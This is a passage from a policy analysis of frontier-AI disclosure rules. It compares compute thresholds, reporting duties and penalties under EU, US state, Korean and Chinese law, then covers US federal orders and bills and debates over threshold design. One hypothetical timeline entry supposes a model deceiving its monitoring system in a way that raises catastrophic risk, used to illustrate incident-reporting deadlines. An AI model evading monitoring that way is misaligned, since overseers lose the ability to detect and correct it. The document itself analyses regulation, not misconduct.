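South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since 22 January 2026, also sets its threshold by training compute. The Act leaves the figure to a decree, and it is generally given as 10^26 operations, the same as in the American states. A company responsible for an AI system above the threshold must identify, assess and reduce its risks throughout the system's life, set up a way to monitor and respond to safety incidents, and submit the results to the Minister of Science and ICT. The Act does not separately require companies to announce a training run. Administrative fines are capped at 30 million won (roughly $20,000), and a company that breaches these safety duties can be fined only if it ignores an official order to comply.

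China's filing duty has no compute threshold and applies only to services offered to the public. Under the Interim Measures for generative AI services, in force since August 2023, a company whose service could shape public opinion or mobilise people has to carry out a security assessment and file details of its algorithm with the Cyberspace Administration. The Measures don't apply to organisations that develop or use generative AI without offering it to the public in mainland China. A company could therefore train a 10^27 FLOP model for its own staff without filing under the Measures, while the provider of a public chatbot trained with a millionth of that compute might have to file. The Measures cover many more products than the American laws, but they aren't designed to identify large training runs.

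### What a developer can keep back

Developers have two serious objections to disclosure. Rivals could learn from an early notice when the next model is coming and how much the company is spending on it. A detailed risk assessment could help attackers because it describes what the model can do and which safeguards failed in testing. The three states address these objections through redaction and confidential filing.

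Developers can redact whatever is necessary from the documents they publish to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity, public safety or national security, or to comply with other laws. They must describe what kind of information they removed and why, as far as those concerns allow, and keep the unredacted version for five years. No official approves the redactions beforehand. An attorney general could presumably challenge a redaction as unnecessary, but would first need some reason to suspect that it was.

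Developers send incident reports and internal-use summaries to the state in confidence, and all three legislatures exempted these documents from public-records laws. The public gets a yearly report of anonymised, aggregated incident information, starting in 2027 in California, 2028 in New York and 2029 in Illinois. Because so few companies are above the threshold, these yearly reports will probably either be very vague or make it easy to guess who was involved.

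Illinois's audits only partly solve the problem. The auditor, which the developer chooses and pays, is the only outsider with a right to see the full documents, and the developer can require it to read them on site without taking notes. The state has a right only to a redacted copy of the audit report.

In the EU, developers give the full information to the authorities, who must protect it. Developers submit documents through EU SEND, a secure platform the European Commission set up to keep them confidential. The published list of systemic-risk models must also protect trade secrets.

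The secrecy objection is strong for the details of dangerous-capability tests but much weaker for the size of a training run. As Erben and colleagues pointed out, a compute total based on chips and time doesn't expose a model's design or data. Rivals would learn very little from a one-line statement at release that a model used more than 10^26 operations, especially when outsiders already publish estimates. The timing is more sensitive for unreleased models, but a confidential notice like the EU's deals with that.

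So the state laws give the public too little information about which models they cover, but they do better on risk. A reader can compare a large developer's framework with the summaries it publishes at release, and the laws forbid materially false or misleading statements, except those made reasonably and in good faith. But a reader can't tell whether the company has left a worrying result out of a summary as a trade secret. The AI Act itself gives the public even less information about risk, because developers send their assessments to the authorities. A European who wants to know how a model did in its safety tests may have to read the report its developer published for California.

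### The laws compared

| Law | Trigger | What goes to whom | When | What stays private | Maximum penalty |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 FLOP | Notice to the Commission; technical documents to the AI Office on request; training-content summary to the public | Notice within two weeks of crossing or knowing the model will cross; summary at release | Notice and technical documents | 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |
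| California SB 53 | 10^26 operations; more duties above $500 million revenue | Framework and transparency report to the public; internal-use summaries and incidents to the state | Report at release; summaries every three months; incidents within 15 days | Redacted passages; summaries and incident reports | $1 million per violation, large developers only |
| New York RAISE Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as California, plus a company filing | Filing before development in the state; incidents within 72 hours | Same as California | $1 million, then $3 million; $1,000 a day for not filing |
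| Illinois Act (from 2027) | Same as California | Same as New York, plus an audit report | Same as New York; framework and yearly audit from 2028 | Same as California, plus parts of the audit report | Same as New York |
| South Korea's AI Basic Act | 10^26 operations, by decree | Results of safety measures to the science minister | After the system reaches the threshold | No public report under this duty | 30 million won |
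| China's Interim Measures | Public service that could influence opinion | Security assessment and algorithm details to the Cyberspace Administration | When offering the service | Most of the filing | Mainly penalties under other laws; suspension of the service |

### One model under every law

A hypothetical American company has $2 billion in revenue and researchers in San Francisco, New York and Chicago. It has never trained a model above 10^25 FLOP, and it plans to sell its next one everywhere except China. It trains that model in 2028, when all of these laws should apply in full. The run uses 10^25 FLOP a week, which takes about 42,000 H100 chips at 40% utilisation.

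- 14 February: The company settles on a run of 1.2 × 10^26 FLOP. It now knows that the model will cross the EU threshold, so the two weeks begin.
- 28 February: The run starts, and the notice to the European Commission is due, along with any argument against the presumption of systemic risk. By now the company should also have filed its details in New York and Illinois and published a framework.
- 6 March: The run crosses 10^25. The EU's duties to assess risks and secure the model now apply. If the company had somehow not seen the crossing coming, its notice would be due by 20 March.
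- 8 May: The run crosses 10^26. South Korea's safety duties probably begin to apply, but the company has nothing to file in any American state.
- 22 May: The run ends.
- 28 May: Illinois's audit duty begins, 90 days after the company started training. That assumes the company qualified as a large frontier developer on the first day. Illinois left California's phrase "intends to use" out of its definition, so the company could argue that it qualified only on 8 May, which would move the date to 6 August.
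- 1 June: Staff start using the model, and the company assesses the risks of internal use.
- 1 September: On a three-month schedule, summaries of that assessment go to all three states. This is probably when they first learn that the model exists, six months after training began.
- 18 September: The company releases the model with a transparency report. One document can serve all three states, as long as the risk summaries are machine-readable for Illinois. In the EU, the company publishes its training-content summary and gives its business customers their documents. It must already have appointed an EU representative. It files nothing in China.
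- 2 October: The company discovers that the model has been deceiving its monitoring system in a way that materially raises catastrophic risk. New York and Illinois must have a report by 5 October and California by 17 October. If the event is also a serious incident under the AI Act, the AI Office must hear without undue delay.
- 1 December: The auditor delivers its report. The company has until 31 December to publish a summary and a redacted copy.

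If the company had shelved the model on 22 May and never used it, the European Commission would still have the February notice. New York and Illinois would have only the company's contact details and a list of its owners, and California would have no filing.

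## What has the US federal government required, withdrawn and proposed?

For just under fifteen months, the US federal government could make a company report a training run before it produced a model, a power that no state has today. That power came from Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023 and President Trump revoked on his first day back in office. Since then, members of Congress have written bills that mostly follow the state laws instead and would require documents about companies, released models and incidents.

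### What the order required

The order told the Secretary of Commerce to collect reports from any company developing, or intending to develop, a "dual-use foundation model", meaning a general-purpose model with at least tens of billions of parameters that could do well at seriously dangerous tasks, such as helping a non-expert make a biological weapon. The company had to describe its current and planned training, who held the model's parameters, and how it protected them from theft. It also had to report the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to make a model behave dangerously.

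A company can't tell whether a model fits that description before training it, so the order also set numerical thresholds. The general threshold was 10^26 operations. For models trained mostly on biological sequences, such as DNA, the threshold was 10^23, because these models are far smaller than chatbots and would have fallen below the general threshold.

Anyone who bought, built or held a very large computing cluster had to report its location and total computing power. The threshold was a theoretical speed of 10^20 operations a second, with fast links between the machines. Reaching that speed takes about 100,000 Nvidia H100 chips using 16-bit numbers, or half as many using 8-bit numbers. At 40% utilisation, such a cluster would finish a 10^26-operation run in 29 days. The government would therefore learn from the reports who could carry out a large run, and where, even if nobody had announced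 one.

### The quarterly reports

The Commerce Department sent a mandatory survey on 26 January 2024 to companies it believed were developing or planning such models. In September its Bureau of Industry and Security proposed a permanent rule in the Federal Register (2024). Companies would have emailed the bureau each quarter with a list of their large runs and clusters under way or planned for the next six months. The bureau would then have sent detailed questions, which companies would have had 30 days to answer. After its last large run, a company would have had to confirm for seven more quarters that it had nothing to report.

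The proposal applied whether or not the company planned to release the model, so it would have covered models used only internally, which the EU's notification duty does not cover.

With fixed reporting dates, the amount of notice the government received would have depended on when a company decided to start a run. For a run planned for the end of February, a company that decided by mid-October would have given about four and a half months' notice. If it decided in mid-February, its report would have been due on 15 April, about six weeks after the run began. Under the EU's rule, the notice would be due two weeks after the decision in either case.

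The proposal also left some doubt about what counted as one run. It treated fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as training but applied its threshold to "any AI model training run", whereas California adds up all the training behind a model. A company that used 8 × 10^25 operations for pre-training and 3 × 10^25 for reinforcement learning some months later could have argued that these were two runs, each below the threshold.

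The bureau estimated the burden at 5,000 hours a year across all companies, and expected the rule to cover between zero and 15 companies. With 15 companies, that is about 333 hours each, or roughly two months of one employee's time. That labor would cost very little compared with a training run that needs tens of millions of dollars in chip time. The risk of a leak was probably a bigger concern than the paperwork. The bureau called the information "extremely sensitive", and a list of every leading developer's plans for the next six months would have been valuable to rivals and foreign governments. The bureau asked for comments on how to store the data and on whether quarterly reports were too frequent.

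### What companies filed

The law firm Wilson Sonsini wrote in September 2024 that the Commerce Department had already collected initial responses from major AI developers and computing providers. The January survey was mandatory. Hinckley Allen's *Executive Branch Continues to Take Steps to Regulate AI* warned that companies that broke the proposed rule would risk civil and criminal penalties.

The public has learned almost nothing else about these filings. The law behind the survey forbids the government to publish the answers unless the president decides that withholding them would harm the national defence. Nobody outside government can calculate a participation rate without knowing how many companies were surveyed and how many answered. The answers probably concerned plans more than finished models, since the bureau said in September 2024 that the threshold exceeded "all or virtually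 all models in use".

### The Defense Production Act

The order relied on the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that helps the president ensure that industry can supply the national defence. The Act lets the president require reports from any person when "necessary or appropriate" to administer it, including to study what American industry can do. The president had already delegated this power to the Commerce Department, which regularly surveys industries that matter to defence.

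The bureau argued that defence contractors were already building AI into aircraft, radar and cybersecurity software. It said the government therefore needed to know how many companies were training the most capable models, whether those models were reliable, and whether an enemy could steal or disable them, and that it also needed the results of tests for dangerous abilities so it could prepare for enemies who used such models.

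Critics objected that Congress wrote the Act to secure supplies for defence, and that using it to oversee a commercial technology in peacetime stretched it too far. The bureau's argument has no obvious limit, since the armed forces buy almost everything. Still, the Act's wording is broad, and the order required only information, without forbidding training runs or requiring licences for them. The power to study an industry seems better suited to a single survey than to quarterly reporting with no end date. No court ruled on this use of the Act while the order was in force.

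### How the order ended

Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 through Executive Order 14148, which cancelled dozens of Biden's orders at once. Three days later he signed Executive Order 14179, which told officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's AI order and to suspend, revise or rescind whatever conflicted with the new policy. People often mistakenly credit this second order with the revocation. The Commerce Department never finalized its reporting rule.

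Biden could move quickly because he acted without Congress, and the first survey went out 88 days after he signed the order. But no statute required the reports, so the next president could end them with a signature. A final rule might have lasted a little longer, since an agency usually has to invite comments before repealing one, though a hostile administration could have stopped enforcing it in the meantime. The reporting duty was as binding as any in the state laws while it lasted, but it was much less durable. A company that expects a duty to disappear after an election has little reason to hire staff and build systems to comply with it.

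Trump's June 2026 order on AI security sets up a voluntary scheme and rules out mandatory licensing. Any new federal duty to disclose would probably have to come from Congress.

### The FRONTIER Act

Representatives Jay Obernolte, a California Republican, and Lori Trahan, a Massachusetts Democrat, introduced the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925) on 23 July 2026. It grew out of the Great American AI Act, a much broader draft they had released in June. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) uses the same 10^26 threshold as the state laws. It would also adopt their requirements for transparency reports and, for large developers, safety frameworks and internal-use summaries, along with yearly audits like those in Illinois.

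The bill would require large developers to register, but as in New York and Illinois, the registration would cover the company and not its training runs. The bill would not require developers to give notice of a run or to include training compute in the transparency report.

In other respects the bill is stronger than the state laws:

- A developer that redacts a published document must send the full version to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. In the states, the developer only has to keep it.
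- Theft of a model's parameters is a reportable incident even if nobody gets hurt. The deadline for reporting an incident is 72 hours.
- Penalties reach $1 million per violation, and each day counts separately, so a report that is 30 days late could cost $30 million. They apply to every frontier developer, including the low-revenue start-up that California can't fine.

The bill defines size partly by spending. A "large" developer has earned more than $50 million and spent at least $1 billion on AI development over the past three years. A "very large" one has earned more than $5 billion and spent at least $10 billion. Because a company must meet both conditions, a laboratory that has spent $3 billion but earned nothing would stay in the lowest tier and would not need a framework or audit.

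Very large developers must also hire a government-licensed evaluator with access to unredacted records and staff. The evaluator reports to the developer and the Under Secretary at the same time, at least every six months. It must judge whether the developer's precautions are adequate, a much broader task than the Illinois auditor's, which is to check whether the company followed its own framework. The evaluator's work also covers internal use, so these reports are the most likely way for the government to learn of a very large developer's unreleased model.

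The Under Secretary could raise the compute threshold by regulation but could not lower it. If developers learned to train dangerous models with less compute, Congress would have to pass another law to cover those models.

### Trahan's revision and the rival bills

Trahan released an outline of a revised bill on 19 November 2026. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) cites a Politico report that the new version would expand incident reporting. It would also require developers to disclose and undergo audits of recursive self-improvement, the use of AI systems to build their successors with few people involved. These requirements could fill part of the gap left by the 2023 order, because such work happens inside a company, often long before a release. How much they would fill depends on the bill's full text, which Trahan had not published by the end of November.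 Obernolte had not signed on to the changes, and Trahan may go ahead without him.

Anthropic has shown lawmakers a draft of its own, the AEGIS Act. According to Baker Botts' *Anthropic Proposes Its Own AI Safety Bill* (2026), it would require developers to test their models, publish safety plans and reports on new models, and report major incidents to the Commerce Department. The draft builds on a framework Anthropic published in June, which would cover companies that train very large models and have either more than $500 million in yearly AI revenue or more than $1 billion in yearly AI research spending. The framework would therefore cover a laboratory that has no revenue but spends enough on research, while the FRONTIER Act leaves a laboratory with no revenue in its lowest tier.

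The draft also limits what the government can do with the information it receives. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* reports that only the Commerce Department could seek to halt a model, and it would have to persuade a federal judge that the model posed an imminent risk of mass casualties or more than $1 billion in damage. Under the FRONTIER Act, the Secretary of Commerce could issue the order directly, and the developer could challenge it afterwards. Anthropic has an interest in limiting this power, since the government forced it to suspend its most advanced models for nearly three weeks in June. Charlie Bullock of the Institute for Law & AI, a think tank, called the draft "pretty reasonable" but weaker than the FRONTIER Act.

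Representatives Josh Gottheimer, a New Jersey Democrat, and Mike Lawler, a New York Republican, introduced the American AI Security Act on 10 November. According to MeriTalk, developers would give the National Security Agency access to a model before release, along with information about its training, safety tests and deployment plans. The agency would have 30 days to examine the model, and could take another 30. The developer would generally have to follow the agency's recommendations before release, but could release the model if the government missed its deadline.

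This would give officials much better evidence than a company's own summary, because they could test the model themselves. But the information would come after training has finished and go to an intelligence agency rather than the public.

| Measure | Trigger | What developers disclose | Status in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Executive Order 14110 and the 2024 proposed rule | Run above 10^26 operations (10^23 for biological models), or a very large cluster | Current and planned runs, security and test results, in confidence | Order revoked January 2025; rule never final |
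| FRONTIER Act, July text | Model above 10^26 operations; more duties with higher revenue and spending | Public frameworks, transparency reports and audit summaries; confidential incident and internal-use reports | Introduced 23 July; sent to two House committees |
| Trahan's revision | Changes to the July triggers not announced | The above, plus disclosure on recursive self-improvement | Outline released 19 November |
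| Anthropic's draft | In its June framework, very large models plus $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending a year | Safety plans, reports on new models, incident reports | Private draft shared with lawmakers |
| American AI Security Act | Release of a "covered" model, under Commerce Department rules | Model access, training information and test results for the National Security Agency | Introduced 10 November; sent to two House committees |

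### Should federal law override the states?

The main obstacle to a federal law has been disagreement over what would happen to state laws. Congress can override state law (preemption), and industry has asked it to do so for years. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year freeze on state AI laws from a budget bill. The June 2026 draft by Obernolte and Trahan proposed a three-year freeze. According to DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), the draft could override all three state laws on frontier developers.

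The FRONTIER Act is narrower. It would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: transparency about catastrophic risk, outside audits and incident reporting. The sponsors' *Section-by-Section Summary* (Office of Rep. Lori Trahan, 2026) names the California, New York and Illinois laws as targets, but a court might read "new" as sparing laws that states have already passed. States could still protect minors, regulate how people use AI, and set rules for their own purchases.

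Supporters of overriding state AI laws mostly argue from cost. In a debate on 1 December, Matt Schruers, who heads the Computer & Communications Industry Association, warned that inconsistent state rules would burden small businesses most (Keith, 2026, *Panelists Debate Federal Preemption as States Take Lead on AI Regulation*). His association estimates that an override would save the federal government about $600 billion through 2035. Broadband Breakfast's *Tech Trade Group CCIA Makes the Case for One AI Rulebook* (2026) notes that this figure depends on the association's own assumptions, and that about $561 billion of it is extra tax revenue the association expects from faster AI adoption.

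The cost argument is weak for disclosure thresholds. A small business can't afford a training run of 10^26 operations, and the three state laws are so similar that one transparency report can serve them all. Where their deadlines differ, a company can meet the shortest. The argument may have some force for state AI laws as a whole, of which legislatures passed 131 in 2025.

A better argument is that catastrophic risk is a national problem. Doug Fiefia, a Republican state lawmaker in Utah who opposes broad preemption, said in the same debate that the federal government should deal with catastrophic risks that cross state lines. A federal office could also receive classified or security-sensitive details that companies would hesitate to send to several state offices.

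Fiefia's main objection is that a freeze would stop states from responding to new risks, because "three years is a lifetime in AI". The record of the past two years supports him. New York copied most of California's law, Illinois added independent audits, and the FRONTIER Act then included audits on nearly the same terms. If Congress had passed the 2025 freeze, it would have had much less state law to draw on.

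Under the July text, the duties to publish a framework, hire an auditor and register would begin a year after the bill became law. If state laws were overridden before their federal replacements were ready, developers could spend months under neither. The AI Verification & Evaluation Research Institute supports the bill, but in a statement on Capitol Releases it asked Congress not to override state laws until the replacements are ready.

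A statute is much harder to undo than an order such as Executive Order 14110, but the FRONTIER Act would still depend on executive branch officials to write the rules, license the evaluators and read the reports. A president who disliked the law could leave those posts empty. The bill partly guards against this by letting state attorneys general receive some of the reports and sue over violations. But they would be enforcing federal duties, and would have no state law to enforce instead if the federal government raised the thresholds or wrote weak rules. Bullock (2026), in *Congress Should Do Something*, called the June draft the best federal framework proposed so far but judged that, because of its sweeping preemption, it would do more harm than good as written.

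Trahan's revision would replace the override with a federal minimum, so stricter state laws would survive. This removes most of the objections above, but someone would have to decide which law is stricter. California's 15-day deadline for reporting an incident would presumably give way to the federal 72-hour deadline. New York's deadline is also 72 hours, but its penalties are harder to compare. Its maximum is $3 million for repeat violations, while the federal maximum is $1 million and grows with each day of a violation, so which is "more protective" depends on how long the violation lasts.

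A floor also gives companies less reason to accept federal disclosure duties, because they would still face different rules in different states instead of the single set of rules they wanted in return. The revision may therefore be harder to pass, though it may also be better policy.

### Executive attempts to override state law

Trump has also tried to limit state AI laws without Congress. Executive Order 14365, from December 2025, created a Justice Department task force to challenge these laws in court. The order also cut off some broadband grants to states with "onerous" AI laws. In February 2026 the White House told the Utah Senate that it was "categorically opposed" to Fiefia's bill, which used the 10^26 threshold and would have required safety plans and incident reports. Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026) reports that the bill cleared a House committee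 without dissent and then died in the Senate.

White House pressure can stop a state bill, but an executive order can't repeal a state law. Alan Butler of the Electronic Privacy Information Center, a civil liberties group, argues in Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026) that the president has no authority to "eliminate" state laws. The order can direct lawyers to sue and officials to withhold money, but only a court or Congress can override one.

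### Prospects in the next Congress

Bills that don't pass before the current Congress ends in early January 2027 will lapse, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them. Democrats won both chambers in November, with at least 259 of 435 seats in the House and 56 of 100 in the Senate. That is enough to pass a bill in the House, but most bills need 60 votes in the Senate, and overriding a veto takes two-thirds of each chamber. Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026) reports that the FRONTIER Act has 11 co-sponsors from both parties. If Trahan goes ahead without Obernolte, she will need the support of other Republicans who accept a floor, and the president will have to sign the bill.

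## Does a compute threshold still pick out the right training runs?

A fixed compute threshold still covers the largest training runs, but it gets less accurate every year. Better methods let developers build a dangerous model with less compute, so more such models fall below the threshold. Meanwhile, chips get cheaper and budgets grow, so more ordinary models rise above it. Lawmakers can't correct both errors by moving the threshold, because lowering it covers more harmless models and raising it misses more dangerous ones.

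### How a capable model can fall below the threshold

The Institute for Law & AI (LawAI) gave three reasons a model below a threshold might still deserve coverage: more efficient training, distillation, and the growing effect of compute used to run a model.

*Algorithmic Progress in Language Models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimated that the compute needed for a given level of performance halves about every eight months, which is an almost threefold gain each year. Suppose that in 2026 it takes 10^26 FLOP to train a model that can seriously help someone build a biological weapon.

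| Year | Compute needed for the same capability | What a 10^26 FLOP run is worth by 2026 methods |
|---|---|---|
| 2026 | 10^26 | 10^26 |
| 2027 | 3.3 × 10^25 | 3 × 10^26 |
| 2028 | 1.1 × 10^25 | 9 × 10^26 |
| 2029 | 3.7 × 10^24 | 2.7 × 10^27 |

A threefold yearly gain in training efficiency compounds to 27-fold after three years, and a developer could then train the same dangerous model without reaching even the EU's threshold of 10^25 operations. If cheaper chips also let a dollar buy 1.35 times as many operations each year, training a model that costs $140 million in 2026 would cost about $2 million in 2029.

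The threefold figure is rough. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimate a halving time of 5 to 14 months, so the three-year gain could be anywhere from 6-fold to about 150-fold. With a 14-month halving time, the model in the table would need 1.7 × 10^25 FLOP in 2029, so the EU threshold would still cover it.

Compute can also misrank the capabilities of two models from the same company. Epoch AI, a research organisation that estimates the training compute of published models, found in *Why GPT-5 Used Less Training Compute Than GPT-4.5* (2025) that OpenAI had used less compute to train the newer and more capable model. OpenAI had found that reinforcement learning on a smaller model gave better returns than more pre-training. A threshold set between the two models' training compute would have covered GPT-4.5 and missed GPT-5. Epoch expected the next generation to use more compute again, because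 reinforcement learning also needs much more compute as developers scale it up, so the drop looks temporary.

Distillation from a larger model can reduce training compute far more. DeepSeek's report on R1, its 2025 reasoning model, compares two ways of further training the same open model with 32 billion parameters. After fine-tuning on about 800,000 examples, most of them written with R1's help, the model scored 72.6% on a hard school mathematics competition. It scored 47% when DeepSeek used reinforcement learning without those examples. If the examples averaged 5,000 tokens and the model went through them twice, the fine-tuning took about 1.5 × 10^21 FLOP. The open model's original training took roughly 3.5 × 10^24, so the total was about a third of the EU threshold.

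A training threshold also ignores the compute a model uses to answer questions. A model with 200 billion active parameters uses about 4 × 10^11 FLOP for each token it writes. If it reasons for 50,000 tokens before answering a question, it uses a hundred times as much compute as it would to write a 500-token answer without reasoning first, but its training compute stays the same.

Users can also run a model many times on the same task. If one attempt to break into a computer system succeeds 5% of the time, and the attempts are independent, the chance that at least one of 100 succeeds is 1 − 0.95^100, or about 99.4%. Repeated attempts work best where success is easy to check, as it usually is with a cyberattack. They are less useful for an essay, or for a weapon that takes months to test. The extra compute costs money at every use, which limits how many people can afford it, but a customer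 can add it long after the developer has filed its disclosures.

### How many models are above each threshold

In *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, Kumar and Manning (2025) forecast how many publicly released models would exceed each threshold. They projected the world's total AI compute, which grows about fourfold a year in their median case, and assumed that 30% to 40% of it would go into training released models. They then divided that share among models of different sizes as developers had done from 2017 to 2023. The table gives their median forecasts, with 90% intervals in brackets.

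| By the end of | Above 10^25 FLOP | Above 10^26 FLOP | Above 10^27 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 | 45 (32–64) | 7 (3–11) | 0 |
| 2026 | 77 (51–119) | 24 (12–38) | 2 (0–5) |
| 2027 | 117 (76–201) | 47 (27–81) | 10 (1–20) |
| 2028 | 165 (103–306) | 81 (45–148) | 27 (9–56) |

These are running totals, so they include old models that few people still use. The yearly additions better indicate a regulator's workload. The median estimates are about 22 new models crossing 10^25 in 2025 and about 48 in 2028.

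Epoch AI counted 24 models above 10^25 at the end of 2024. By April 2025 it counted about 30 above 10^25 and two above 10^26, with six of the 30 released in the previous two months. At that pace the total would have reached about 55 by the end of 2025, which is above the median forecast but inside the interval. This tests only the first few months of a four-year forecast. Kumar and Manning also checked their method against 2020 to 2023, and their intervals contained every observed count, but this is weaker evidence because they had used the same years to set up the model.

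The forecasts count a different set of models from those a law covers. They include Chinese models that no one offers in Europe, but leave out unreleased models, models that other companies have modified, and models not notable enough for Epoch's database. Later counts will also rely largely on outside estimates, because no American state requires developers to publish their training compute.

How much the extra models matter depends on what the law requires. An official can read 48 compute estimates in a few days, but reading 48 full risk assessments and finding their flaws would take a large expert staff. The growth in the number of models is therefore a much better argument against heavy duties at 10^25 than against requiring a short notification.

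### Hooker's critique and the first-filter reply

Sara Hooker, who then led the research lab of the AI company Cohere, made the best-known case against these thresholds in *On the Limits of Compute Thresholds as a Governance Strategy* (2024). She argued that the relationship between compute and risk is uncertain and changes quickly, so fixed thresholds are likely to fail. Small models regularly beat larger ones. In one of her examples, Falcon 180B, a 2023 model with 180 billion parameters, did worse than Meta's Llama 3 8B, which has 8 billion and was released seven months later. By the usual formula, Falcon took about 3.8 × 10^24 FLOP to train and the Llama model about 7 × 10^23, a fifth as much.

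Hooker also objected that almost no model in use in 2024 exceeded 10^26 operations. The American threshold therefore did nothing about harms existing models were already causing, and it rested on a belief that larger models would bring new dangers. She recommended thresholds that adjust as the field changes, and an index that combines compute with other measures of risk.

The usual reply is that a first filter doesn't have to rank models correctly, as long as it misses few dangerous ones. The Falcon and Llama models that Hooker compares were released at different times. At any one time, the most capable models are mostly among those trained with the most compute, and Llama 3 8B was far from the best model of its year. If new dangers appear first in the most capable models, a threshold near the top of the compute range should include the first model with each new danger.

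Disclosure about the first model with a capability also gives governments some warning about later ones. If efficiency triples each year, the compute needed for a given capability falls from 10^26 to 10^25 FLOP in about 25 months. If a developer reports in 2026 that its largest model can help with a biological weapon, governments have roughly two years before others can match it with a tenth of the compute. Distillation could shorten that considerably, though it also requires a larger model to exist first.

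This reply seems right about the frontier, and it is probably enough to justify keeping a compute threshold for disclosure. But it doesn't address Hooker's objection to fixed numbers. If the threshold stays at 10^26 for five years, it will no longer be close to the compute used in the largest runs, and the regulator won't know who has trained comparable models with less compute. The first-filter argument therefore holds only if someone keeps the threshold up to date.

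### Revising the number

According to Kumar and Manning, the EU's AI Office can raise or lower its threshold. American lawmakers have been more reluctant to delegate that power. In comments on a draft of the California report on frontier AI, LawAI warned that the state's legislation would probably omit any way to update its definitions unless someone championed it. This warning proved roughly correct. According to the Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee's *SB 53 APCP analysis* (2025), legislators removed the attorney general's power to adjust a key definition by regulation, to address opponents' concerns. They also raised the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million.

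The July text of the FRONTIER Act from the U.S. House of Representatives would require a review of the thresholds at least every two years, in which the official in charge would have to consider advances in algorithmic efficiency. Those advances are a reason to lower the compute threshold, but the official could only raise it.

This one-way rule lets companies plan around a threshold that never falls, and it prevents officials from extending the law to every software firm by lowering the threshold. But it also removes the only quick way to respond to a discovery that 10^25 FLOP is now enough to train a dangerous model. Letting officials lower the threshold for notices alone, and not for the more demanding duties, would address most of the concern about overreach.

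### A threshold relative to the largest run

A threshold can instead move automatically. Kumar and Manning describe a rule that would cover, for the next three months, any model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used for the largest existing model. Their median forecast is 14 to 16 such models a year through 2028, with no upward trend. A regulator could therefore hire staff for a steady workload, though the 90% interval for 2028 runs from 7 to 35 models. With a cutoff of a third instead of a tenth, the median forecast is six to eight models a year.

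A relative threshold suits a regulator that wants to know about record runs, but it works badly for dangers that appear at a fixed level of capability. If the largest run, and the threshold with it, grows fourfold a year while the compute needed for a given capability falls threefold, the ratio of the threshold to the compute needed for a dangerous model grows twelvefold a year. If both start at 10^26 FLOP, a year later the threshold would be 4 × 10^26 FLOP and the dangerous model would need only 3.3 × 10^25.

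Developers would also need to know the size of the largest run, which its owner may want to keep secret. An authority that receives run notifications could publish that figure each quarter without naming the company. In a country without such notifications, the threshold would depend on outside estimates, which a company could dispute in court.

### Capability tests

A trigger based on what a model can do would address the danger more directly. The Center for AI Policy, an advocacy group, drafted a bill that puts an AI system in a high-concern tier if any of its capabilities could pose major security risks. In *RTFB*, a blog post on the draft, thezvi notes that the next tier down starts at 10^24 FLOP, which he thought was too low.

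A capability test is hard to use as a trigger for run notification because the model doesn't exist yet. A version of California's vetoed SB 1047 used a forecast instead. According to *Thoughts on SB 1047*, that version covered models trained with less than 10^26 operations if the developer expected them to match what models above 10^26 could do in 2024. Developers can often make such forecasts by training a series of small models and extending the trend.

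That clause would have lowered the threshold automatically as methods improved. If methods became three times as efficient each year, it would have covered models trained with about 3.7 × 10^24 operations by 2027, which cost around $5 million to train. It would have missed fewer dangerous models but applied to more small companies every year. Each company would also have judged for itself whether its model was likely to be good enough to count, and people could have reached different answers about the same model.

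Capability tests work better after training, when they can show which models above a low compute threshold need more than a notice. In its June policy framework, Anthropic (2026) proposes a compute threshold now and suggests that a capability threshold may make sense later if dangerous models get cheaper to train.

### Testing the company instead of the model

Dean Ball and Ketan Ramakrishnan proposed a bigger change in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance* (Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, 2025). They would regulate the company as a whole if it exceeded a threshold on a measure such as yearly spending on AI research, possibly $1 billion. They argue that much of the risk depends on how well a company protects its secrets, how it uses models internally, and how it combines them with other software, rather than on any single model.

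A spending test also still works well when training becomes more efficient. A laboratory that learns to train a model with a tenth of the compute usually spends the savings on more research, so it stays above the threshold. Splitting one run into two, or moving compute from training to use, makes no difference. Accountants can check the spending figure, though they would need rules on what counts as AI research, particularly at companies that also build advertising or recommendation systems.

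A revenue test like California's misses a rich laboratory that sells nothing, while a spending test can exempt a profitable company that trains large models cheaply. Ball has also used other measures, including a test of 25 million monthly users in the United States, averaged over a year, for one section of a draft statute.

A company test can't replace a compute threshold for deciding which training runs must be reported, because it only identifies companies. Each company may start hundreds of runs a year, most of them tiny. The sensible approach is to use a financial test to choose the companies and a fairly low compute threshold to choose the runs.

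### The dispute over 10^25

Anthropic's framework is one such combination. It pairs a compute threshold of 10^25 FLOP with a test of $500 million in AI revenue or $1 billion in research spending. A government agency would review the criteria at least once a year.

On 17 October 2026, soon after news of Anthropic's draft bill came out, David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, attacked its compute threshold in a post on X. According to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026), he thought some of the ideas could be reasonable for true frontier companies, but that the bill would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley". On 30 November, according to EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* (2026), he put leading models at roughly 10^27 FLOP, about 100 times the proposed threshold,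 and warned that compliance costs could favour the best-funded laboratories.

Sacks is right that 10^25 FLOP no longer marks the frontier. At $2 an hour per chip and 40% utilisation, a run of that size costs about $14 million, which many start-ups can raise. His figure of 10^27 is a round number from a political argument, but it is consistent with Kumar and Manning's median forecast of two models above that size by the end of 2026.

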